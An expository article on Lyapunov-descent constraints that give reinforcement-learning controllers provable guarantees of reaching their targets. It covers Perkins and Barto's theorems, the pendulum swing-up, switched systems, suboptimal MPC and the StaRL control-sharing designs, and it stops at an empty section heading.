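# Lyapunov-descent constraints on actions: guarantees of safety and performance in optimal control

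## Control problems, Lyapunov functions and limits on an agent's actions

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system, and the number falls as the system runs. Control engineers have long used such functions to prove that a machine under a given controller will settle where it should. Around 2000, a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst used them to restrict a learning agent, whose behaviour nobody could predict in detail, to actions that lower the function. This rule is a Lyapunov-descent constraint on actions, or descent constraint for short. The number falls whichever of these actions the agent chooses, and that alone is enough to prove things about where the system can go and where it must end up.

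A descent constraint combines Lyapunov methods with reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, observe that Lyapunov methods bring a system to its target but generally ignore the cost of getting there. Reinforcement learning aims directly at low cost, but on large problems it does not guarantee that the system ever reaches the target. The constraint provides that guarantee and leaves the agent free to reduce cost using the actions it still allows.

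### The control problem

The usual model is a Markov decision process with a finite or infinite set S of states. At each time t = 0, 1, 2, …, the system is in a state sₜ and the agent picks an action aₜ from the set A(sₜ) of actions available in that state. This produces a cost cₜ and a next state sₜ₊₁, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend only on sₜ and aₜ. The starting state s₀ may also be random.

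A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks: for each state it gives a probability distribution over A(s). The value of a policy is its expected total cost,

V^π = lim (τ→∞) E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γ^τ c_τ ],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less (or for just as much, if γ = 1). An optimal control problem is the search for a policy that makes V^π as small as possible.

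Many such problems have a target set T, the states the agent should reach. If the task ends on arrival, T is also called the goal set, and no cost accrues afterwards. In a minimum-time problem, the cost of each step is the time it takes, so the total cost is the time to the goal. A real robot arm can drift out of its goal position after reaching it. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002), the fullest statement of the approach, therefore also covers what happens after the agent reaches the goal.

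An action here can be a whole control law rather than a single push. The law is a formula that continuously sets a motor's torque based on the state, and the agent applies it for a fixed time, such as one second. The agent then chooses once a second which law to run. This lets learning algorithms, most of which work in discrete steps, control systems that move continuously, such as pendulums and robot arms.

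### Why a learning agent needs limits

An agent that learns by trial and error has to explore, which means taking actions that look worse than the best one it knows. Many agents do this by acting at random on a fixed fraction of steps (one in ten in Perkins and Barto's pendulum experiments). Early performance is often poor, and for many algorithms later performance does not improve steadily either. When there are too many states for a table, the agent estimates costs with a fitted formula, which is called function approximation. Several popular algorithms, including Q-learning, can then diverge, meaning that their estimates never settle. Learning by trial and error can also be dangerous. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto and colleagues let a simulated robot learn with raw accelerations as its actions, and it hit the walls more than 200 times.

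Switching off learning stops the exploration, but nobody has checked the resulting policy in every state. Gordon (2000) proposed running each change that a learner suggests through a model checker, a program that automatically verifies properties of a system, and adopting only the changes that pass. Perkins and Barto caution that model checkers work best with finitely many states, whereas the problems they study have continuous states. They instead limit the actions before learning starts, so the policy itself never needs to be checked.

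### Stored energy and Lyapunov functions

Perkins and Barto use two examples to show that one can be sure a motion will end without knowing where or when. A ball rolling across a flat floor loses kinetic energy to friction until it stops, and a mechanical watch runs down as its spring unwinds.

A mass on a spring with friction shows the calculation. Let y be its position and v its velocity, with y′ = v and v′ = −qy − pv, where the positive constants q and p stand for the stiffness of the spring and the strength of the friction, and the prime means the rate of change over time. The energy is H = ½v² + ½qy². Its rate of change is

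H′ = v·v′ + q·y·y′ = v(−qy − pv) + qyv = −pv².

This is never positive, and it is zero only when v = 0, at the instants when the mass reverses direction. Course material from Stephen F. Austin State University (2020) bases its definition on this behaviour. L is a Lyapunov function for a system if dL/dt ≤ 0 along every solution that is not already at rest, with strict inequality except at isolated times. In the plane of positions and velocities, the solutions cross the contour lines of L only from higher values to lower ones. A system that enters a sublevel set of L (all states where L is at or below some value) therefore stays in it.

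Most of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require solving the equations of motion. Tedrake (2024) points out in *Underactuated Robotics* that even for a pendulum with no friction and no motor, the exact solution involves elliptic integrals that give little insight. Checking the sign of a derivative takes one line. A function whose step-by-step conditions prove something about whole trajectories is called a certificate. It can be a physical energy, an error or a distance to the desired state, as long as it falls. When time runs in steps, we compare L before and after each step instead of checking the derivative.

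### From some action to every action

A system with a motor does not have one future, so whether L falls depends on what the controller does. A control Lyapunov function is a function that at least one available action can make fall in every state outside the target set. Albertini and Sontag, in *Continuous Control-Lyapunov Functions for Asymptotically Controllable Time-Varying Systems*, describe it as an abstract "energy" or "cost". In the simplest case the system obeys x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state and u the control, the target is the origin, and the function V is smooth. The requirement is then that for every x ≠ 0 there is some u with

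∇V(x) · f(x, u) < 0,

which means that V falls along the motion that u produces. Albertini and Sontag prove, under technical conditions, that a continuous function of this kind (with a version of the inequality that does not need derivatives of V) exists exactly when some control can steer the system towards the target set from every starting point. Smooth ones can fail to exist even then.

The traditional way to use such a function is to find, in each state, one control that satisfies the inequality, and to apply it. The proof then covers that one controller. Perkins and Barto's step is a change of quantifier. Write s′ for any state that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. Then:

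- L is a control Lyapunov function if, for every s outside T, *some* available action gives L(s′) < L(s).
- The agent obeys a descent constraint if, for every s outside T, *every* action it may take gives L(s′) < L(s) or lands in T.

The theorems require slightly more than that L decrease, typically that it drop by at least some fixed Δ > 0, though weaker versions require it to fall only with some probability or on average. A designer can meet the constraint by removing the actions that violate it or by constructing a set of actions that all satisfy it.

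Because every available action decreases L, the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. The guarantee holds whether the agent is learning, acting at random or following a policy it learned earlier, and even if its learning algorithm diverges. The choice of algorithm, exploration and divergence still greatly affect performance. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a suitable L may be hard to find, and that the constraint can exclude behaviour that would also have reached the goal and performed better.

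### Where the idea came from

Lyapunov devised his functions late in the nineteenth century to study the stability of differential equations, and the technique is still called his "second method". Kalman and Bertram (1960) surveyed it for control engineers in two papers, one on differential equations and the other on difference equations, which move in discrete steps. A system can descend on the same Lyapunov function in more than one way, and a designer can use this freedom to pursue a secondary aim. Perkins and Barto trace this observation back at least to Kalman and Bertram's survey. Later control theorists used the freedom sometimes to reduce cost and sometimes to improve robustness. Perkins and Barto say their new contribution is to give it to a learner whose choices one cannot trust.

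Singh and colleagues had come close to this in 1994. They wanted a mobile robot to reach a goal quickly without touching the walls, and they had two safe controllers, each of which follows the slope of its own smooth function over the floor plan. One controller drives the robot straight away from walls; the other makes it skirt them. The learner could not choose accelerations at all. It chose only a number k(s) between 0 and 1, and the robot moved by the mixture

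(1 − k(s)) · π_D(s) + k(s) · π_N(s),

where π_D is the controller that avoids walls and π_N the one that skirts them. At a wall every such mixture points away from the wall. Away from the walls the one thing that can go wrong is that the two slopes cancel exactly and strand the robot, and the algorithm can test for that. The guarantee holds for a robot that can change its velocity at will; with a limit on acceleration it is no longer strict, although the risk is still lower. Nor does the trick carry over to other problems, since, as Perkins and Barto note, a mixture of two Lyapunov functions does not in general keep the useful properties of either.

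Sascha Engelbrecht, then a postdoctoral researcher in the Amherst laboratory, started the work on descent constraints proper. His 2000 technical report with Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto already contains the central claim, that limiting the available controls can guarantee that the agent reaches the target during learning as well as after it. Perkins and Barto published two conference papers in 2001, *Lyapunov-Constrained Action Sets for Reinforcement Learning* and *Heuristic Search in Infinite State Spaces Guided by Lyapunov Analysis*. The second applied the idea to planning, where a search through infinitely many states may otherwise never find a solution. A shorter version of the approach is listed in the contents of AAAI's spring 2002 symposium *Safe Learning Agents*, and the long journal article came out that December.

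### Five properties worth proving

Perkins and Barto replace the vague words "safe" and "reliable" with five properties of the sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … In each property, T is the set of interest, such as the safe states or the goal states. The last property also requires a measure of distance to T, a function d that is zero on T and positive everywhere else.

| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
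| 1. Remain in T | if s₀ ∈ T, then sₜ ∈ T for all t ≥ 1 | A system that starts in T never leaves it |
| 2. Reach T | sₜ ∈ T for some t ≥ 0 | The system enters T sooner or later |
| 3. Reach and remain in T | for some τ, sₜ ∈ T for all t ≥ τ | From some time on, the system is in T for good |
| 4. Return to T infinitely often | sₜ ∈ T for infinitely many t | The system may leave T but always comes back |
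| 5. Converge to T | d(sₜ) → 0 as t → ∞ | The distance to T shrinks to nothing |

Each can hold on every possible trajectory or, more weakly, with probability 1, where the probability is over the random start, the random transitions and the agent's own random choices.

A system that reaches T and remains there also has the reaching, returning and converging properties. Convergence does not imply reaching, because the system can approach T for ever without entering it, and it does not limit how far the system strays on the way. Tedrake gives an example of motion in the plane in which every trajectory, except one resting at the origin, tends to a single point, but a trajectory that starts just to one side of that point goes all the way round a circle before coming back. An engineer who wants the system to avoid dangerous states on the way also needs property 1, for a set that contains the starting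 state and excludes the dangerous ones.

A guarantee of infinite return can be nearly worthless. In one of Perkins and Barto's test problems, random disturbances bring a pendulum within about 30 degrees of upright infinitely often, with probability 1, under any controller.

For systems with infinitely many states, all five properties are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle them in every case. Even simple-looking continuous systems can simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A Lyapunov function still settles the question for the one system it fits, but there is no general method for finding one.

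### The pendulum

One example recurs throughout this literature. A rigid pendulum has a motor at its pivot, and the agent must swing it from hanging at rest to balancing upright in the shortest possible time. Let θ be the angle from upright and u the torque of the motor. With unit mass, unit length and unit gravity the motion obeys

θ″ = sin θ + u, with |u| ≤ 0.225.

The limit on u prevents the motor from lifting the pendulum straight to the top. Gravity's torque reaches 1 when the pendulum is horizontal, more than four times the motor's maximum. Full torque held in one direction from rest lifts the pendulum only about 26 degrees before it swings back. The agent therefore has to swing it back and forth, adding energy with each swing. Perkins and Barto count the task as done when the length of the vector (θ, θ′) is at most 0.01, so the pendulum must be almost exactly upright and almost still.

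The mechanical energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ½θ′²,

where 1 + cos θ is the potential energy and ½θ′² the kinetic. It is 0 for a pendulum hanging at rest and 2 for one standing upright. The value 2 is special for another reason: a pendulum with exactly that energy, wherever it is, will swing up and approach the upright position with the motor off, more and more slowly, without overshooting. That reduces the swing-up to getting E to 2. Hence the Lyapunov function

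L = 2 − E,

the energy still missing. It starts at 2 and is positive as long as E is below 2, and the target set for the descent is the set of states where L = 0. L is not a measure of how upright the pendulum is. At the very bottom of its swing, moving at speed 2, the pendulum has L = 0 while pointing straight down.

For the pendulum, each of the five properties has its own T. Remaining among the states with E ≤ 2 is a safety requirement, since a pendulum with too much energy moves fast enough to damage the equipment. The swing-up succeeds when the pendulum reaches E = 2. Once the motor is off, the pendulum should ideally reach the small region around upright and remain there, and converge to the upright position itself.

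How the motor changes L takes one line to work out:

E′ = −sin θ · θ′ + θ′θ″ = −sin θ · θ′ + θ′(sin θ + u) = θ′u, so L′ = −θ′u.

Gravity cancels out of the rate of change of L, so torque in the direction of motion lowers L and torque against it raises L. (Tedrake measures the angle from the hanging position and gets the same product of torque and velocity.) But when the pendulum turns round, θ′ is zero and no torque changes L. If L had to fall at every instant, the agent would therefore have no allowed action at each turning point. Perkins and Barto compare L at the beginning and end of an action lasting one second. Over that time, a carefully designed control law lowers L by at least a fixed amount from any starting state, unless the pendulum reaches E = 2 first.

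## When every allowed action is certain to descend

If every action open to an agent lowers L by at least a fixed amount, anyone can compute in advance how long the agent can take to reach the target set. Perkins and Barto prove this as their Theorem 1. Take a set T of states, a function L that is positive at every state outside T, and a fixed number Δ > 0. Assume that for every state s outside T, every action a in A(s) and every state s′ that may follow, either

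s′ ∈ T or L(s) − L(s′) ≥ Δ.

Then from any state s outside T the system enters T within

k = ⌈L(s)/Δ⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has taken k actions, where k is at least L(s)/Δ, and the system has still not entered T. Each action lowered L by at least Δ, so L is now at most L(s) − kΔ, which is zero or less. But L is positive everywhere outside T, so the system must have entered T.

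For the pendulum, L = 2 − E starts at 2. Perkins and Barto prove that a suitable Δ exists but do not give its value. If Δ were 0.05, the pendulum would have all the energy it needs after at most 2/0.05 = 40 actions, or 40 seconds if each action lasts one second. An agent whose actions typically lower L by 0.1 would need about half as long.

The proof does not require L to be continuous or the number of states to be finite. Transitions can be random as long as every possible outcome descends. If any possible outcome fails to descend, however unlikely it is, the guarantee needs a different proof.

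### On the way to T and after arrival

The same arithmetic limits where the system can go. After j steps outside T, L is at most L(s₀) − jΔ, so the system stays in the sublevel set of its starting value until it enters T. How much protection this gives depends on the shape of L. If L grows without limit as the state moves away from T, each sublevel set is bounded and the system can't stray far. For a pendulum that starts at rest, the limit excludes nothing, because L ≤ 2 means E ≥ 0, which is true of every state. The ceiling on energy that Perkins and Barto claim as a safety property comes instead from ending each action when E reaches 2, even if its one second is not up, after which the motor adds no energy.

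Theorem 1 compares L only when the agent chooses an action, so a control law that runs for a second could let L rise and then bring it down again before the next choice. The pendulum's energy-raising laws never do this, because they always push in the direction of motion.

Once the system is in T, the descent premise no longer applies, and the next action could take the system out again. Showing that it stays in T requires an argument that doesn't rely on descent. For the pendulum, Perkins and Barto switch the motor off, which holds the energy at 2 while the pendulum swings to upright. Their simulation used time steps of 0.01 seconds and usually overshot E = 2 by about 0.0001, so they replaced zero torque with a braking torque of −100 · sgn(θ′) · (E − 2), where sgn(θ′) is the sign of the velocity.

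Even when no choice of actions can keep the system in T, the theorem still bounds the time it takes to return. If L is at most some number M in every state the system enters on leaving T, the system returns within ⌈M/Δ⌉ steps of each departure. This is much stronger than guaranteeing only that it returns infinitely often.

### The agent as a black box

The proof only adds up the drops in L that the premise guarantees, so the result holds for any policy that chooses among the allowed actions. Even an opponent who knows L and wants to delay arrival cannot delay it beyond step k.

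Control theorists describe such a system as a difference inclusion. An ordinary difference equation gives each state one successor. A difference inclusion gives it a set of successors,

sₜ₊₁ ∈ F(sₜ), where F(s) contains every state that may follow an allowed action in s,

and any sequence that obeys this rule is a possible trajectory. The agent's choices and the system's randomness select one trajectory, and the theorem covers them all. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (MPC is model predictive control, a method of repeated planning), define a Lyapunov function for a difference inclusion by its worst successor:

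sup L(s′) ≤ L(s) − α(|s|), with the supremum over all s′ in F(s).

Here |s| is the distance from the target, the origin, and α is a function that is zero at zero and grows with distance.

To cover every agent, the guarantee requires every allowed action to descend. Suppose the pendulum agent may also apply full torque in one fixed direction for a second. An agent that starts from rest and always picks this action repeats the same small swing forever, and L never falls below about 1.9. Perkins and Barto included actions of this kind in one of their experiments, and lost the guarantee for any agent that does not explore. The descending actions were still available, but the agent did not have to use them. A state with no allowed actions satisfies the requirement trivially, so a designer must also check that the agent always has at least one allowed action.

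### Why L must fall by a fixed minimum

A function can fall at every step and still not get anywhere. Imagine that L starts at 2 and that the agent has infinitely many actions, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where action n lowers L by 2⁻ⁿ. Any one of them, repeated often enough, brings L down to zero. But an agent that takes action 1, then action 2, then action 3 produces the values

2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, …, that is, L = 1 + 2⁻ᵗ after t steps.

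L decreases forever but stays above 1, so it never reaches zero. Each action has its own positive minimum drop, but no positive number is below all of these minimums.

With finitely many states the problem cannot arise, since L takes finitely many values and the smallest gap between two of them serves as Δ. With finitely many actions, it is enough to find a minimum descent for each and use the smallest. Perkins and Barto do this for two pendulum control laws that differ in strength. Applying full torque in the direction of motion does not guarantee a minimum, because near an angle where that torque balances gravity, a slow pendulum hardly accelerates and can gain almost no energy in a second. They therefore halve the torque near those angles, so that it no longer balances gravity and the pendulum starts moving.

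A proportional drop is a common substitute for a fixed one. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, work with functions that satisfy L(s′) ≤ γL(s) for every successor s′, with γ between 0 and 1. L then shrinks geometrically towards zero, so the system converges to the target but may never reach it. It does enter every sublevel set {L ≤ ε} with ε > 0. With γ = 0.9 and a start at L = 2, L is below 0.01 after 51 steps. Theorem 1 also applies if we take T to be the set where L ≤ 0.01. Outside T, each step lowers L by at least 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which gives a limit of 2,000 steps. This limit is correct but almost forty times as large as 51, because it counts every step as lowering L by only 0.001.

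### Actions that descend on different functions

All the actions must also descend on the same L. It isn't enough that each would bring the system home if the agent used nothing else. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) gives a small example with two matrices,

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

The state is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the target is (0, 0). Action A₁ turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), and action A₂ turns it into (0, 2x). Either action, taken twice in a row, sends every state to the target. Each action also has a Lyapunov function. L₁ = |x| + 3|y| falls whenever the agent takes A₁ in a state other than the target, and L₂ = 3|x| + |y| does the same for A₂. An agent that alternates between the two actions gets the following.

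| Step | State | L₁ | L₂ | Action | Change in that action's function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | A₂ | L₂ falls from 3 to 2 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 6 | 2 | A₁ | L₁ falls from 6 to 4 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 4 | 12 | A₂ | L₂ falls from 12 to 8 |
| 3 | (0, 8) | 24 | 8 | A₁ | L₁ falls from 24 to 16 |

Each action lowers its own Lyapunov function but raises the other action's function by more than that function fell in the previous step. As a result, the state grows by a factor of four every two steps.

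No continuous function L that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere can decrease under both actions. Alternating the actions from (4⁻ⁿ, 0) leads to (1, 0) after 2n steps, so L would have to be larger at (4⁻ⁿ, 0) than at (1, 0) for every n ≥ 1. But these starting points approach the target as n grows, so the value of L at them must approach zero, while L(1, 0) is positive.

One remedy is to limit how often the agent switches actions. If it had to take each action at least twice in a row, the state would be zero after two steps. Control theorists call such a rule a dwell-time condition. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) develops the theory for several Lyapunov functions. A single common function is the special case in which no limit on switching is necessary. With such a limit, the guarantee depends on the order of the agent's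 actions, and someone has to enforce that order.

### When a common function must exist

A switched system is one that jumps between several laws of motion. If each of the agent's actions is one of these laws, then a guarantee for every agent is what the literature on switched systems calls stability under arbitrary switching. A common Lyapunov function is sufficient for this stability. Is it also necessary, or could a set of actions be safe for every agent even if no such function L exists?

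If, from each state s outside T, there is a limit on how long any agent can take to enter T, then a Lyapunov function exists. Let L(s) be the largest number of steps any agent can take to enter T from s. L(s) is at least 1 outside T, and after any action, either the system is in T or at most L(s) − 1 steps remain, so L satisfies the premise of Theorem 1 with Δ = 1. A designer who wants a deadline that holds for every agent can therefore require a Lyapunov function without excluding any system that has such a deadline.

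The classical results concern convergence to a point in continuous time. Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*, reviews them for a finite family of laws x′ = f_p(x) that all rest at the origin. A common Lyapunov function V must satisfy

∇V(x) · f_p(x) ≤ −W(x) < 0 for every x ≠ 0 and every law p,

where W is one continuous function that sets a rate of descent for all the laws, much as Δ does in discrete time. If V also grows without limit far from the origin, all trajectories converge at a rate that does not depend on the switching. Conversely, if they all converge in this uniform way, a common V exists. Hante and Sigalotti (2010), in *Converse Lyapunov Theorems for Switched Systems in Banach and Hilbert Spaces*, prove a corresponding equivalence for exponential convergence in infinite-dimensional systems, including those with infinitely many laws to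 switch between.

These theorems are little help in finding a Lyapunov function. Computing my L above requires knowing the longest possible journey from every state, and the classical formulas contain the system's solutions, which Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid computing.

Finding a common Lyapunov function is hard even when each action multiplies the state by a matrix. Ahmadi and Jungers (2018), in *SOS-Convex Lyapunov Functions and Stability of Difference Inclusions*, recall that a stable switched linear system in discrete time always has a common Lyapunov function that is a norm, or measure of length. *Polynomial Norms* adds that this norm can always be the d-th root of a polynomial of degree d, but the number and size of the matrices put no limit on d. For one pair of 2 × 2 matrices, a computer search finds no such norm at degree 2 or 4 but finds one at degree 6. No known procedure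 always decides whether a given set of matrices is stable under arbitrary switching.

Liberzon shows that stable linear laws whose matrices commute (A₁A₂ = A₂A₁) remain stable under any switching. Because the order of the laws doesn't matter, one can gather the time spent under each law into a single stretch. At least one of those stretches grows without limit and drives the state to zero. Such laws also have a common quadratic Lyapunov function, which one finds by solving one matrix equation per law. The two matrices in the table don't commute: A₁A₂ multiplies x by four and sets y to zero, while A₂A₁ multiplies y by four and sets x to zero.

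An agent that blends actions needs a further condition. Suppose two allowed actions lead from s to s₁ and s₂, both lower on L, and the agent's blend leads to the point halfway between. If L has a hump there, the blend can go up. Ahmadi and Jungers give a nonlinear example in which a common Lyapunov function for the separate actions fails to make the blends stable, and they prove that a convex one suffices. The reason is that a convex function at a midpoint is never above the average of its values at the two ends:

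L(½s₁ + ½s₂) ≤ ½L(s₁) + ½L(s₂) < L(s).

### Search through infinitely many states

A planning program that searches for a path to a goal also chooses among actions, but it tries them in a model first. The A* algorithm, which Perkins and Barto study in their 2001 paper on heuristic search, can miss a solution when there are infinitely many states. It always extends the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the steps of an endless path cost ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the path's total cost never reaches 1. With remaining costs estimated at zero, A* keeps extending that path and never returns a solution that costs 2.

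If every action lowers L by at least Δ or enters the goal set, no path is longer than ⌈L(s₀)/Δ⌉ steps. If there is also no randomness and each state has finitely many actions, the search tree is finite and A* must finish. A real-time search, which looks only a few steps ahead before each action, also reaches the goal, because every available action lowers L or enters the goal set.

If only *some* action descends in each state, a path to the goal of at most that length still exists. A search that tries all paths of one step, then all paths of two steps, and so on, will find it, but a search that follows one branch to its end before trying another may not. Even a search that is guaranteed to find a path may be slow. With two actions per state and a limit of 40 steps, for example, there are about a trillion possible paths.

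### Planners that stop before they find the best plan

In model predictive control, the controller plans N inputs ahead, applies only the first, measures the new state and plans again. For nonlinear systems, the optimiser may not find the best plan in the time available. As Pannocchia and colleagues recount, Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings established in 1999 that stability does not require the best plan, a result with the slogan "feasibility implies stability". Under suitable conditions, it is enough for the plan to meet the constraints and improve on a well-chosen starting plan.

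Write u = (u(0), …, u(N−1)) for the plan and x(0), …, x(N) for the states it would produce. The plan costs

J(x, u) = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V_f(x(N)),

where ℓ is the cost of a step and V_f is a charge for the final state. The plan must end in a terminal set around the target. Within that set the designer already has a controller κ that keeps the state inside and lowers V_f by at least the cost of each step.

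After applying u(0), the controller builds a starting plan for the next round, known as a warm start. It drops u(0) from the old plan and adds one input from κ at the end. Dropping u(0) saves ℓ(x, u(0)). The added input costs no more than the fall in V_f that it brings about, so

cost of the warm start ≤ J(x, u) − ℓ(x, u(0)).

The optimiser may now return any feasible plan that costs no more than the warm start. If the old plan cost 10 and its first step accounted for 3, the new plan may cost anything up to 7.

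The cost J of the current plan thus serves as L, and the plans that pass the test are the allowed actions. Because J depends on the plan as well as on the physical state, Allan and colleagues treat the two together as one extended state, whose possible successors form a difference inclusion. They prove that J is a Lyapunov function for it. Their proof also requires that a plan's cost be at most V_f(x) close to the target, so that the plan shrinks to zero along with the state. Some plan always qualifies, either the warm start or the plan that follows κ throughout.

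There is no fixed Δ here, because the cost of a step shrinks near the target and J falls ever more slowly. The system converges to the target but is not guaranteed to reach it exactly. However, Allan and colleagues assume that a step at distance r from the target costs at least α(r), for some increasing function α that is positive for r > 0. While the system is at least ε away, J therefore falls by at least α(ε) per step, so by Theorem 1 the system comes within ε of the target after at most ⌈J/α(ε)⌉ steps.

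Makarow, Rösmann and Bertram (2021), in *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking*, use this freedom to reduce the computation that planning requires. Move-blocking holds the planned inputs constant over several steps at a time, which leaves the optimiser fewer numbers to choose but may rule out the best plan, and even the warm start. Their basic scheme keeps a stabilising plan in a buffer and applies it whenever the optimiser fails to find a better blocked plan.

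## When descent happens only with some probability

Random disturbances can push L up after an action that should have lowered it, and then Theorem 1 no longer applies. For such systems Perkins and Barto prove a weaker result, their Theorem 2, which requires only that descent always have some chance of happening. Take T, L and Δ as before, and let p and q be fixed positive probabilities. Assume that

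- L has a finite least upper bound U outside T, and
- at every step outside T, whatever came before, the agent picks with probability at least q an action that, with probability at least p, leads into T or lowers L by at least Δ.

The system then enters T with probability 1 from any state outside it, and the chance that it is still outside after k steps shrinks exponentially with k.

The probability q depends on the agent, while p depends on the system. In one of Perkins and Barto's test problems, a simulated three-joint robot arm, each of five control laws either brings the arm to its target within one second or lowers L by at least Δ when there are no disturbances. The disturbances average zero, so there is some probability p that the arm ends up close to where it would have been without them, in which case L falls by at least, say, Δ/2. If the agent may use only these five laws, q is 1.

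### Waiting for a run of descents

For the proof, let n = ⌈U/Δ⌉. Since L is never above U outside T, n descents in a row are enough to reach T, as in Theorem 1. Each step is a descent with probability at least pq, whatever came before, so a block of n steps consists entirely of descents with probability at least (pq)ⁿ. Hence

P(the system misses T through m blocks of n steps) ≤ (1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ.

The right-hand side goes to zero as m grows, which proves both claims. The expected number of blocks is at most 1/(pq)ⁿ, so the expected time to reach T is at most n/(pq)ⁿ steps.

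The bounds on how long the system takes to reach T depend heavily on pq. Suppose n = 5. The system eventually reaches T with probability 1 whether pq is 0.9 or 0.05. If pq = 0.9, a block succeeds with probability 0.59, and the chance of missing T through ten blocks, or 50 steps, is at most about 0.00013. If pq = 0.05, a block succeeds with a probability of about 3 in 10 million, and the bound on the expected time is 16 million steps, or about half a year if each action lasts one second.

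The 16 million is an overestimate because the proof ignores runs that start in one block and end in the next. Counting those runs reduces the expected wait for five descents in a row to about 3.4 million steps. No argument from the same premises can give a smaller figure, because some systems take that long. In one such system, L starts at 5, falls by 1 with each descent, and returns to 5 on every other step. If L instead stayed constant between descents, any five descents would be enough, and the expected time would be 5/0.05 = 100 steps. Almost all of the delay therefore comes from possible increases in L between descents.

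### What certain descent gave and chance does not

Theorem 1 puts an absolute limit on the time to the goal. Perkins and Barto note that there is no such limit under Theorem 2, so a designer can only set a deadline with some risk of missing it. In the example with pq = 0.9, the system misses a deadline of 50 steps at most about once in 7,500 runs.

The system may also leave the sublevel set in which it started. The only upper bound on L outside T is U, which rules out no states because U is defined to be at least as large as L everywhere outside T. For an engineer who relies on sublevel sets to keep a machine away from dangerous states, losing this guarantee is probably worse than losing the deadline. The guarantee of infinite return still holds if the premise holds whenever the system is outside T, because the system then returns to T with probability 1 after each departure.

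### Why L needs an upper bound

Suppose a walker on the whole numbers is trying to reach 0, and L is the walker's position. At each step the walker moves down by 1 with probability 0.4 and up by 1 with probability 0.6. L always has a fixed chance of falling by a fixed amount, but a walker who starts at 10 has less than a 2% chance of ever reaching 0. As the walker drifts away from 0, the number of descents needed grows without limit. An upper bound on L prevents this by limiting how many descents can be needed.

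Perkins and Barto concede that a global upper bound is unusual in the literature on stochastic stability, but defend it as easy to check in their problems. Computer scientists use the same condition to prove that programs with random steps halt. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) restates a rule that McIver and Morgan published in 2005. Under this rule, a program halts with probability 1 if some whole-number function of its state is bounded above and below and falls with probability at least ε on each pass through the loop. The rule also covers "demonic" choice, in which an adversary, in the same role as the untrusted agent here, makes every decision that the program leaves open.

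In one of their examples, a loop starts with x = 1 and adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, counting modulo 3 (so 2 + 1 gives 0), until x is 0. No function of x can fall on every pass, because x can go from 1 to 2 and back. But x itself falls with probability at least ½ on each pass and never exceeds 2, so the rule applies.

The proofs are also similar. *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs* (2016) and *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) both count consecutive descents to show that the probability of halting from every state is at least some fixed positive number. They then apply a zero-one law, under which a probability with such a lower bound must equal one. The block argument takes a little more work but also yields a rate.

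Requiring an upper bound excludes some systems that reach their target. If the walker moves up or down with probability ½ each, it reaches 0 with probability 1, although the expected time is infinite. No function satisfies the premises of Theorem 2 for this walk. If one did, there would be a fixed n such that the walker could reach 0 within n steps from every starting point, but a walker at n + 1 needs at least n + 1 steps. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) uses this walk to show that the 2005 rule is incomplete. McIver and colleagues drop the upper bound for functions whose expected value never rises.

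With finitely many states and actions there is no such gap. If every possible agent reaches T with probability 1, a suitable L can be built in layers. L is 1 in each state where every action has some chance of leading straight into T, 2 in each remaining state where every action has some chance of leading into T or a state with L = 1, and so on. If some states never received a value, each would have an action certain to lead to another such state, and an agent could use those actions to avoid T forever.

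### Three ways to share control with a learner

The 2000 report by Perkins and colleagues already contains a version of Theorem 2 and three designs that they call StaRL (stable reinforcement learning). Two of the designs pair the learner with a controller C that lowers L by at least Δ at every step. At each step, the learner acts with probability r and C acts with probability 1 − r.

- In StaRL1, the learner always has control but may take only actions that lower L by at least Δ.
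- In StaRL2, the learner shares control with C and may take any action that does not raise L.
- In StaRL3, the learner shares control with C and may do anything.

StaRL1 satisfies Theorem 1, so it reaches the target within a bounded number of steps. StaRL2 and StaRL3 reach it with probability 1 for any fixed r below 1, but their worst-case times differ greatly. Under StaRL2, L never rises, so in the worst case C needs n turns in total. Under StaRL3, the learner can undo everything C has achieved, so C may need n turns in a row. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on the expected number of steps for n = 5, at the values of r that Perkins and colleagues tried on the pendulum. StaRL1 would take at most 5 steps.

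| Learner's share of control, r | StaRL2 | StaRL3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 161 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 3,900 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 10 billion |

Ten billion one-second steps take about 320 years. A learner trained to reach the target efficiently will rarely behave so badly, but the guarantee is meant to hold for untrusted learners.

StaRL2 also guarantees that the system never leaves a sublevel set of L once it enters, because neither the learner nor C can raise L. StaRL3 does not guarantee this. Perkins and colleagues conclude that StaRL1 and StaRL2 extend to regulation problems, in which the system must stay near a point or approach it, but that StaRL3 does not do so directly. They add that the designs do not require a learner, and that any heuristic controller that seems to work well could take its place.

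### Exploration as a source of guarantees

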